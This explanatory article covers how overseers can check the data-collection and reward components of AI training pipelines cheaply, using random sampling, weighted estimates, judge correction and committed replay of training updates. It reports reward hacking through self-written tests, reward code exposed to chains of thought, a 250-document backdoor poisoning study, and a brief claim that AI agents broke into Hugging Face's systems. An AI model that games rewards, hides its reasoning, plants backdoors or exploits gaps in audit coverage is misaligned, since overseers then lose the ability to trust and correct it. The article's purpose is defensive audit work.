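# Checking the data-collection and reward components of AI training pipelines without re-running them

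## Training pipelines and the two ways a component can fail

Developers build a modern AI model in a series of stages called a *training pipeline*. They gather text, code and records of work, filter this material, train a model on what remains, and then let the model attempt tasks while a program or another model scores the attempts. The *data-collection component* is whatever gathers, generates, labels or filters the training examples. The *reward component* is whatever scores the model's outputs during training. Each stage depends on the output of the previous one, so a fault in either component ends up in the finished model, often without an obvious sign.

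An *overseer* is whoever has to judge whether a component works. This could be an engineer at the company, an outside auditor, or perhaps another AI system. With unlimited money, the overseer could collect the data again, score every output again by a better method, train a second model, and compare the results. Few overseers can afford this, so the practical question is how much they can learn about a component for a small fraction of the cost of repeating its work.

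### From raw data to a trained model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on massive and varied data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they adapt the base model to its uses. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. Pipelines for coding models show these post-training methods most clearly, because anyone can run code and observe the result.

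The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline. Collection starts from merged pull requests, which are code changes that a real project has accepted. From each change, the collector derives a task with a written description, a runnable copy of the repository, and tests that decide whether a solution is correct. The accepted change serves as the reference solution, or gold patch. An agent then writes a script that installs the software and runs the tests, and a second agent tries the script in an isolated container. The pipeline keeps an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear in the structured test output and the results repeat from run to run. This stage produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

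Next, a model works through the tasks while software logs what it does. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) defines a *trajectory* as the logged sequence of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations, such as a shell command and its output. A filter decides which trajectories become training demonstrations. The simplest filter keeps those that passed the tests. An overseer who wants to recheck the filter's decisions later needs the verdicts as well as the trajectories. Some collectors store both. The one in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) keeps trajectories, reward signals and the outputs of the checking program.

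Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on the demonstrations to produce new weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A careful developer also records the settings, the order of the examples, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

During reinforcement learning, the model in training goes by the name *policy*. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt by the policy at a task, with its actions and output. The reward component scores each rollout, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy attempts each prompt several times and the algorithm compares every attempt with its siblings:

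$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly the update makes that attempt more or less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass (reward 1) and the other 12 fail (reward 0), each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The formula uses only the rewards, so an undeserved pass gets the same advantage as a deserved one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty graders, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts. The stage leaves behind rollouts, scores and another series of checkpoints.

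### Graders, reward models and trusted checks

A reward component can be a *grader* or a *reward model*. A grader is a fixed program or a prompted model that scores an output, and the standard example is a set of unit tests. Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which people judge a sample of outputs, supervised learning fits the reward model to those judgements, and the policy then trains against the reward model's scores. A reward model therefore has its own data-collection component, and mistakes there affect the policy through the reward model's scores. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model for open-ended quality, where no deterministic test exists,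 and warns that the scores are noisy, so a higher score does not always go with a better response.

Graders have a different kind of gap. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on LeetCode problems in an environment where a policy can write its own test function and the grader will run it. The problem's real test suite would catch a policy that exploits this, but in many settings such a stronger test takes too many resources to run on every rollout. It can instead serve as a *trusted check*, which the overseer takes as correct and applies to a few items to judge a less demanding grader. An output that this grader accepts and the trusted check rejects is a *wrong pass*.

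Taking a trusted check as correct can be a strong assumption. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a careful trusted check on 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding problems. Two families of AI models read the tests and flagged every assertion that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but departed from the gold patch in the disputed detail, and then ran the tests on it. The check therefore never reported an error based on a model's opinion alone, but if neither family flagged an assertion, it accepted that assertion without running anything.

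### An invented coding pipeline

Suppose a developer trains a coding model in two stages. First, the collector gathers 50,000 demonstration trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, keeping only those whose final patch passed the task's tests. The developer then runs 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step uses 16 prompts with 16 responses each, the batch shape in Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, which gives 256 rollouts per step and 128,000 in total.

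A test run costs $0.01. A trusted check, such as having an AI agent read the patch, write new tests for it and run them, costs $2. Grading the entire run with the ordinary tests costs $1,280, while a trusted check of every rollout would cost $256,000, and checking the demonstrations too would add $100,000. An overseer with $2,000 can afford 1,000 trusted checks, fewer than one for every hundred rollouts. The overseer's *audit budget* is the number of trusted checks or the amount of recomputed training they can afford.

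### Fidelity and fitness

In this pipeline, the collector's only declared rule is to keep a trajectory only if the tests pass. The collector can fail in two quite different ways.

Suppose that on some tasks an installation error stops the test command before any test runs, but the command still exits normally and the collector counts this as a pass. The 50,000 demonstrations then include untested patches. This is a failure of *fidelity*, meaning that the component did not carry out its declared computation. Suppose instead that the collector runs every test and drops every failure, as declared, but many of the tests are so loose that a patch can pass them without fixing the bug. This is a failure of *fitness*, because the component carried out the declared computation correctly but did not produce the data the developer wanted.

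The two cases require different evidence. Rerunning the tests on all 50,000 patches costs $500 and reveals the skipped filter. It doesn't reveal the loose tests, because a loose test gives the same wrong answer every time. The overseer needs trusted checks to find those, at $2 each.

Both failures occur in practice. The KwaiKAT Team warns that validation by exit codes or surface-level logs can accept environments that never execute the intended tests, which is nearly the same as the installation error above. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) recounts how earlier claims that training tolerates "100% noisy" data did not hold up, because the checking program had wrongly rejected some correct answers and the supposedly all-wrong training set therefore contained them. A declared exclusion can also fail at a leading company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran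 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Claude model's review of Anthropic's risk assessment included the objection that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

Reward components can have fidelity failures too. Anthropic aims not to train its models against their chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, because a model trained this way might learn to hide its reasoning. In its risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*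 argues that someone reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would likely have caught the error in a few person-hours. At a rate of 8%, about eight of those inputs would have shown it. Redwood adds that the reader must know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. Fidelity means agreement with a declaration, so nobody can check a component's fidelity if the declaration hasn't been written down. Reading 100 random inputs can also miss rare faults, and would almost certainly have missed an earlier exposure that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

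The best numbers on fitness come from *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The standard gate for coding datasets requires a task's tests to fail on the buggy code and pass on the gold patch. Liu and colleagues ran this gate faithfully, and 17,861 of 21,099 tasks passed. An AI agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches and scored them with the scorer used in training. A wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed the gate. This is the share of tasks on which a wrong pass is possible. The share of a policy's rollouts that are wrong passes depends on what the policy tries, and could be far lower, or higher once the policy has found a trick.

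Unlike fidelity, fitness also depends on what the developer wanted. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 122 of 1,136 test-passing trajectories (10.7%) as "lucky passes", in which a weak process still produced a correct patch. A developer who wants working patches can keep these, but one who wants demonstrations of good engineering should probably discard them. Some fitness failures can't be traced to any individual bad item. Anthropic traced one episode of excessive refusals to an imbalance between datasets, and with such an imbalance each example can look harmless when read alone.

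### What a test of the finished model leaves open

A trained model may write good code even if its training data or rewards were flawed, so testing the model is not enough to show that they were sound.

A higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that a pipeline's components work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised a model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. An overseer who saw only the gain from random rewards would have approved them. Arctic-SWE contains a milder case. Training on tasks that had been checked only to confirm that they ran raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 47.4% to 62.0%. Yet an audit of the wider pool found loose tests on nearly a third of the tasks that passed this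 check.

The reward curve is not a reliable guide either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model trained on entirely wrong labels lost accuracy but received 149% more reward on average than one trained on clean labels, because the wrong labels matched mistakes the model already tended to make. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

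A bad final model is just as hard to interpret, because the same data can yield very different models. Liu and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. With tests and reward rules fixed, the success rate stayed at around 80% under one version of the training software and reached 95.8% after they fixed rounding differences, stale cached state and scheduling. Training with an existing public recipe collapsed by the eleventh pass through those tasks, and someone who saw only that result might well have blamed the tasks. Results also vary by chance. When Li and colleagues ran one audit rule from the same starting checkpoint with three random seeds, wrong passes made up between 36% and 52% of rollouts near the end.

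A developer can separate the causes by changing one component, holding everything else fixed and training again, preferably with several seeds. Liu and colleagues did this for their filtered data. This method provides good evidence, but an overseer hopes to avoid the expense of retraining. A single overall score is not enough to establish that any one component is sound.

### What checking costs and what it requires

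An overseer who repeats work may have to pay for new data collection, labelling and training. Collecting again means rebuilding environments, and even after the KwaiKAT Team's improvements only 57.2% of attempted builds succeeded. Labelling again means paying for fresh judgements from people or strong models, which may be no better than the old ones. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Training again is often the most expensive step. For a model of only 4 billion parameters on four H100 chips, *CODESKILL* (2026) reports about 20 hours of supervised fine-tuning and about 210 hours for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning alone used about 840 chip-hours. Comparing two versions of a reward component over three seeds would take six such runs, or roughly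 5,000 chip-hours.

Cheaper checks avoid these bills but need access of their own.

| Check | Data | Logs | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a random sample | Sampled items and a complete list to draw from | The filter's or grader's verdict on each item | None | Trusted checks on the sample |
| Replay: recompute a small recorded part of a run and compare it with the record | The exact batch | Settings, random seeds, optimizer state | Checkpoints before and after | That part of the run |
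| Predict what data will teach | The dataset or a large sample | None | A base model or small stand-in | Passes over the data |
| Attack a grader | Tasks with known answers | None | None for a program, but the grader itself | Test runs |
| Test a reward model | Outputs with trusted judgements | None | The reward model, or permission to query it | Scoring only |
| Audit rewards during training | Prompts and rollouts | Rewards at each step | None | Trusted checks throughout the run |

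The table omits permission to query the finished model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit needs at least this black-box access, because it lets the auditor firmly attribute what it observes to the system. They concede that such access cannot show whether the developers followed good practice. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. Their own experiments on audits of model behaviour suggest that an auditor can sometimes make up for missing access with more data or compute, though the amounts needed may be different for pipeline audits.

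Outsiders' access varies widely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model released with checkpoints from every major stage, data mixtures, settings and training code. Goyal and colleagues describe much more limited access after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven pre-agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

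A full set of logs is weak evidence if the developer could have rewritten them before handing them over. To make later changes detectable, the developer can early on publish a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record that no altered version will match. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose chaining commitments and proofs to show that each stage's inputs are the previous stage's outputs. They found methods for several separate stages but, as of mid-2025, no working system that joined them end to end.

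## What a random sample of a component's output can show

Suppose the developer of the invented coding pipeline has published a commitment to the complete list of 50,000 demonstration trajectories. An overseer can then pick a random sample and run a trusted check on each trajectory in it. The commitment has to come first, because a developer who already knew which trajectories would be picked could clean up those and leave the rest. From the sample, the overseer can draw conclusions about the unchecked trajectories, with an error that can be calculated.

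### How many faults a clean sample can rule out

If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, one random draw misses the faults with probability $1-p$, and $n$ draws all miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic's two reward-code errors occurred at rates of 8% and 0.01%. The chance that 100 random inputs miss every case is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%, for the first error and 99% for the second. These figures treat the draws as independent, which is nearly right when the sample is a small part of the whole.

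An overseer who finds no faults can turn the formula around and ask how large $p$ could still be. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of $n$ randomly sampled outputs finds no defects, the "rule of three" gives $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the true share of defective outputs. If the true share were higher, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no defects.

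In the coding example, 400 clean checks cost $800 and put the bound at 0.75%, which allows about 375 bad trajectories in 50,000. If the whole $2,000 is spent on 1,000 checks and all come back clean, the limit falls to about 150. Lowering it to 50 would take 3,000 clean checks and cost $6,000.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used this rule on an AI judge that removed correct answers from a dataset meant to contain only wrong ones. The researchers inspected 100 random verdicts, added any error patterns to the judge's prompt, and repeated this with a new sample. The final 100 contained no errors, so they put the judge's error rate at no more than 3%. They needed a new sample because rechecking the old one would only have shown that the judge now handled the cases they had just fixed.

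The same project also shows how little a very small sample can establish. In a first inspection of 20 random items labeled "incorrect", 8 (40%) were actually correct. The full cleaning process later removed 16.4% of the data, which is outside the sample's 95% interval of roughly 19% to 64%. Chance could explain the gap, though it would produce one this large only about one time in a hundred, or the first inspection may have used a looser standard.

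All of this assumes that the trusted check recognizes every fault in the sample. If it recognizes only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(ns)$. If the check misses half the faults, the upper bound of 375 bad trajectories becomes 750. An overseer can estimate $s$ by re-examining a sample of items that passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* re-examined 79 random tasks that its audit of SWE-Gym had cleared, and found that 2 had tests that reject correct fixes. This rate suggests that the audit missed about 23 flaws among the 910 tasks it cleared, or about 80 at the top of the 95% interval. The audit had found 1,091 flaws, so it probably caught well over 90% of the total.

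### Checking suspicious items more often

Overseers usually have some idea of where faults are likely. *Stratified sampling* uses this by splitting the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 trajectories come from environments whose installation log contains a warning. The overseer runs 200 checks on these and 200 on the other 45,000, and finds 40 faulty trajectories in the warning group and 2 in the rest. The estimate weights each group's fault rate $\hat p_h$ by its share of the data, $N_h/N$:

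$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h = 0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2.9\%$$

Simply counting faults in the sample would give 42 out of 400, or 10.5%. That is more than three times too high, because half of the checks went to a tenth of the data.

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which two survey statisticians published in 1952, extends this to designs in which every item can have its own chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sample $S$ includes item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a faulty item and 0 for a sound one, the estimated number of faults is

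$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A trajectory from the warning group had a 1-in-25 chance of selection, so it counts for 25 trajectories. One from the rest had a 1-in-225 chance, so it counts for 225. The estimated total number of faults is $40 \times 25 + 2 \times 225 = 1{,}450$, which is again 2.9% of 50,000. This estimate is sensitive to faults among the ordinary trajectories, since finding one more there would have added 225 to the total.

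The signal that defines the strata need not be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, which was a poor guide to the probability of being right. The paper used questions with known answers, simulated 5,000 audits for each design, and compared the estimated accuracy with the true one. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each stratum received checks in proportion to its size, and 4.56 points when every stratum received the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, which is worse than the proportional split but better than the equal one. The equal split does help in the invented case, where most of the faults are in a small group. There the 95% interval is ±1.4 points, compared with ±1.6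 for 400 checks without strata.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest uses in production to estimate each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Each item has its own selection probability, which grows with its views and with a risk score from an existing safety model. The score affects only which items are sampled, not whether they are judged to break the policy, and dividing each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability removes the bias the score introduces. A small constant gives even items that the safety model scores as harmless a chance of selection.

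A weighted estimate of the fault rate works only if every item has a known selection probability above zero. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, because a single item with a very large weight can dominate the result (*Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, 2026). An engineer who reads the largest or most doubtful items first gives everything else a probability of zero, and no unbiased estimate of the unread items then exists without further assumptions (*Counting Under Disagreement*, 2026). Reading the worst-looking items may still be a good way to find bugs, but it can't give a fault rate for the dataset.

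The probability of checking an item can change as the audit proceeds. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets it depend on everything seen so far, but not on the item's own unseen verdict. The same condition applies to choosing which rollouts to audit during reinforcement learning.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted checks

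An overseer could also have a cheap AI judge read all 50,000 trajectories. The judge's average would have almost no sampling error, but it could be badly biased, and reading more items wouldn't remove the bias because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in a judge's prompt. On one benchmark, a skew toward "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points, while an equal skew toward "no" left the judge close to human consensus.

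The rarer the faults, the larger the share of a judge's flags that are false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items violate a policy and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are false.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, corrects the judge's average by its mean error on a small random sample. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge flags item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ be the trusted verdict on a checked item $j$. With $N$ items in total and $n$ trusted checks, the estimated fault rate is

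$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 50,000 trajectories. The overseer runs trusted checks on 400 of them, chosen at random. The judge had flagged 32 of these. The checks confirm 20 of those flags, reject 12, and find no faults that the judge missed. The mean error is −12/400, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%.

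The 400 checks alone would also have given 5%, since they found 20 faults. The judge's contribution is a narrower interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the half-width of the 95% interval as

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its verdicts. With $N$ at 50,000 the second term almost vanishes, so the width depends on how much the errors vary from item to item. A judge that wrongly flagged 16 of the 400 trajectories and missed 4 faults would have the same mean error of −3 points. Its mistakes vary more, however, and the corrected interval would be slightly wider than if the overseer had ignored the judge.

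*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a tuned version that avoids this. It takes the average of the trusted checks and adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's average over all items and its average over the checked items. A weight $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives, in effect, the plain correction. The best weight here is about 0.6 for the more accurate judge and 0.5 for the other.

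| 95% interval around 5%, from 400 trusted checks | Judge with 12 wrong flags, no misses | Judge with 16 wrong flags, 4 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the judge | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Plain correction | ±1.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Tuned correction | ±1.4 points | ±1.7 points |

At one cent per trajectory, the judge costs $500, which would pay for 250 more trusted checks. Using 650 trusted checks and no judge gives ±1.7 points, and only the tuned correction with the more accurate judge does better. Estimating $\lambda$ from a small sample also adds some uncertainty, which the table leaves out.

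Choi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result with an older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction. This method estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then uses those rates to calculate the true share of right answers. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet correcting for its errors took four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a judge could score well while separating right answers from wrong ones poorly. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, so these results probably understate how many labels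 a judge can save, but they are still a good reason to calculate the saving before paying for one.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it does require the checked items to come from the same population as the unchecked ones, as they do if the overseer chooses them at random from the whole list. Checking only flagged items would break this rule. In the example, 12 of the 32 flags were wrong, so the measured error would be −37.5 points and the corrected fault rate would fall below zero. Using last month's trusted checks to correct this month's trajectories also breaks the rule, but the result may look reasonable.

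The overseer must also finalize the judge before looking at the trusted verdicts. If someone rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 400 checks, its measured error on them shrinks, and a correction based on that error will be too small for the other 49,600. An overseer who revises the judge after seeing the verdicts therefore needs to draw a new sample.

### Error rates in recent audits

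Recent audits suggest that overseers of training data should expect fault rates far above a fraction of a percent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that about 10.5% of labels were wrong in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents sorted into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked every label over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each one they rejected or doubted.

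A random sample of 1,000 documents would have given that figure to within ±1.9 points, in roughly two days at the same pace. The full review added corrected labels for individual documents and precise rates for each category, which ran from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Even with such large differences, stratifying by category would have improved precision only slightly. At the published rates, a proportional stratified sample would need only about 5% fewer checks than a plain one to estimate the overall rate equally well. The strata would have been more useful for showing the overseer where to look.

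Larson and Leach also explain why software that searches for label errors could not replace the readers. These tools train a model on the labels and flag items where the model's predictions differ from the labels. The errors in this collection followed consistent patterns, so a model learned them and confidently predicted the wrong labels. However, the 10.5% figure depends partly on the auditors' own judgement. The original release did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote the definitions themselves, and many of the errors in the letter category involve an unclear distinction between letters and memos.

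Error rates in data for reinforcement learning can be much higher. *Noisy Data is Destructive* took a random sample of 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them. They found 372 wrong items, or 62%, with a sampling error of about ±4 points. A sample of 50 would have been enough to reveal a serious problem.

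In the SWE-Gym audit, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Two of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, examined 45 assertions that the audit's AI models had flagged. They agreed that 33 of them required something the task did not determine.

Those errors were concentrated in hard tasks. In a training set of 512 tasks from the collection, 74% of the tasks that a small base model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Never-solved tasks made up 15% of the training set but 54% of the pool it was drawn from. Applying the training set's average error rate to the pool without reweighting would therefore greatly underestimate the pool's error rate.

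The same audit checked 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests of tasks it had kept. At least 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% remained undetermined, so the true share of wrong patches could be between 26.1% and 63.4%. These patches came from a model's ordinary attempts, so this share is not comparable with the 30% of tasks that Liu and colleagues found could pass a wrong patch.

The rate an audit finds applies only to the population it sampled. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong fixes in 6.9% of the released SWE-smith trajectories it probed, but these came from 12 repositories that were not randomly chosen from the 123 available.

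### Faults too rare for a sample to find

A random sample of a few hundred items would have exposed any of these problems. It offers much less protection when a tiny number of bad items can do damage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents an attacker needs to plant in pre-training data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

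For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, which grew with model size. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, producing 72 models.

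The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The formula for missed faults gives the chance of finding a poisoned document by random sampling. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If ordinary documents were about as long, the dataset held some 155 million documents, and $p$ was 250 in 155 million, or about 0.0000016. An overseer who read 1,000 random documents would have a 99.8% chance of missing all the poisoned ones. Reading 100,000 would still leave an 85% chance of missing them all. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires reading about 1.9 million documents, which at $2 each would cost more than $3.7 million. If ordinary documents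 were shorter, the dataset would hold more of them and the review would cost more.

Sampling makes the attack even harder to detect in larger datasets. If a random sample of $n$ documents from a collection of $N$ is clean, the collection could still contain about $3N/n$ bad ones. For a given sample size, that number grows with the collection, while the attack still needs around 250 poisoned documents. For the smallest model in the study, the overseer would have had to check roughly 86,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, less than a twentieth of the number needed for the largest model.

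Sampling works better on smaller datasets. If 250 of the 50,000 demonstrations in the coding example were poisoned, $p$ would be 0.5%, and 400 random checks would have about an 87% chance of including at least one poisoned demonstration. The reader would still have to recognize it, and some data can change a model's behavior in ways no reader could see.

For pre-training data, the overseer needs a way to narrow the search. Suppose a program that needs little compute scans all 155 million documents for passages of random tokens and flags 0.01% of them, including all 250 poisoned ones. About 1.6% of the 15,500 flagged documents would be poisoned, and the overseer would have a 95% chance of finding one by checking fewer than 200 at random. But the scan works only because someone knew to look for gibberish. If an attacker's 250 documents read like ordinary web pages, the scan would miss most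 of them, and the overseer would again have to read millions of documents.

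## Checking that the declared computation was carried out

A random sample of the 50,000 committed trajectories shows what the list contains, but not whether the developer trained the model on that list or whether the rewards in the reinforcement-learning stage came from the declared grader. An overseer could settle both questions by repeating the run and comparing the results. That would take as much computation as the original run, but checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it.

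### Checking a matrix product with random vectors

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, all of them square with $n$ rows. The textbook method of computing the product takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1979 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way to check it. The overseer draws a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

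$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes three products of a matrix with a vector, or about $3n^2$ multiplications.

If the claim is right, the two sides always agree. If it is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ equals $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that do not involve $r_j$, so at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ can make that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent trials with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or under one in a million. For $n = 4{,}096$, 20 trials take about 1 billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for recomputing the product.

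The developer has to hand over $C$ before the overseer draws $r$, because a developer who knew $r$ could construct a wrong $C$ that passes. The arithmetic also has to be exact, since rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when the developer computed the product honestly. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the test to integer matrices, where rounding does not arise. But a training update involves many matrix products and other operations, so current systems for checking training mostly recompute a few updates in full.

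### Committing to a run and replaying parts of it

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the program that performs each update.
2. During training, the developer records the complete state before and after each update, along with the batch of data, and publishes a commitment to each record. The complete state includes the optimizer's running averages, the position in the dataset and the state of the random-number generator, because all of these affect the next update.
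3. After the developer has published the last commitment, the overseer chooses updates at random.
4. The developer hands over the records of the chosen updates. The overseer confirms that they match the commitments, recomputes each update from its starting state and batch, and compares the result with the recorded end state.

The overseer must also confirm that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that the last state is the released model. Otherwise a developer could commit to an honest run and release a model from a different one. The overseer can confirm both by comparing commitments, without recomputing anything.

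The chance of catching a false update is the chance that a random sample of updates includes one. If a developer falsified 1% of 100,000 updates, replaying 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false update, while repeating only 0.3% of the training. If the developer falsified a single update, the same number of replays has about a 0.3% chance of catching it.

Some attacks need few updates. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a developer put each of them in a different update, 300 replays would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one. Putting several in each update would lower that chance.

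Replay is also less efficient for short runs. The reinforcement-learning stage of the invented coding pipeline has 500 updates, so 1% is only five updates. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, the overseer must replay 225 updates, nearly half the run.

Graders are much easier to replay. The overseer runs the declared tests again on a stored rollout and compares the result with the recorded score. At a cent per test run, rechecking 300 scores costs $3 and rechecking all 128,000 costs $1,280, so in this pipeline the overseer can afford to recheck every reward. Replaying updates then confirms that the model was trained on those scores and no others.

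The idea of replaying parts of a training run goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021). The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier recomputes the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest updates tend to be small. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), later researchers showed that a trainer can forge logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires.

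### Recording every update without slowing the run

Committing to the full state after every update can be slow. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) needed around 15 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model. Doing this after each of 100,000 updates would take more than 17 days.

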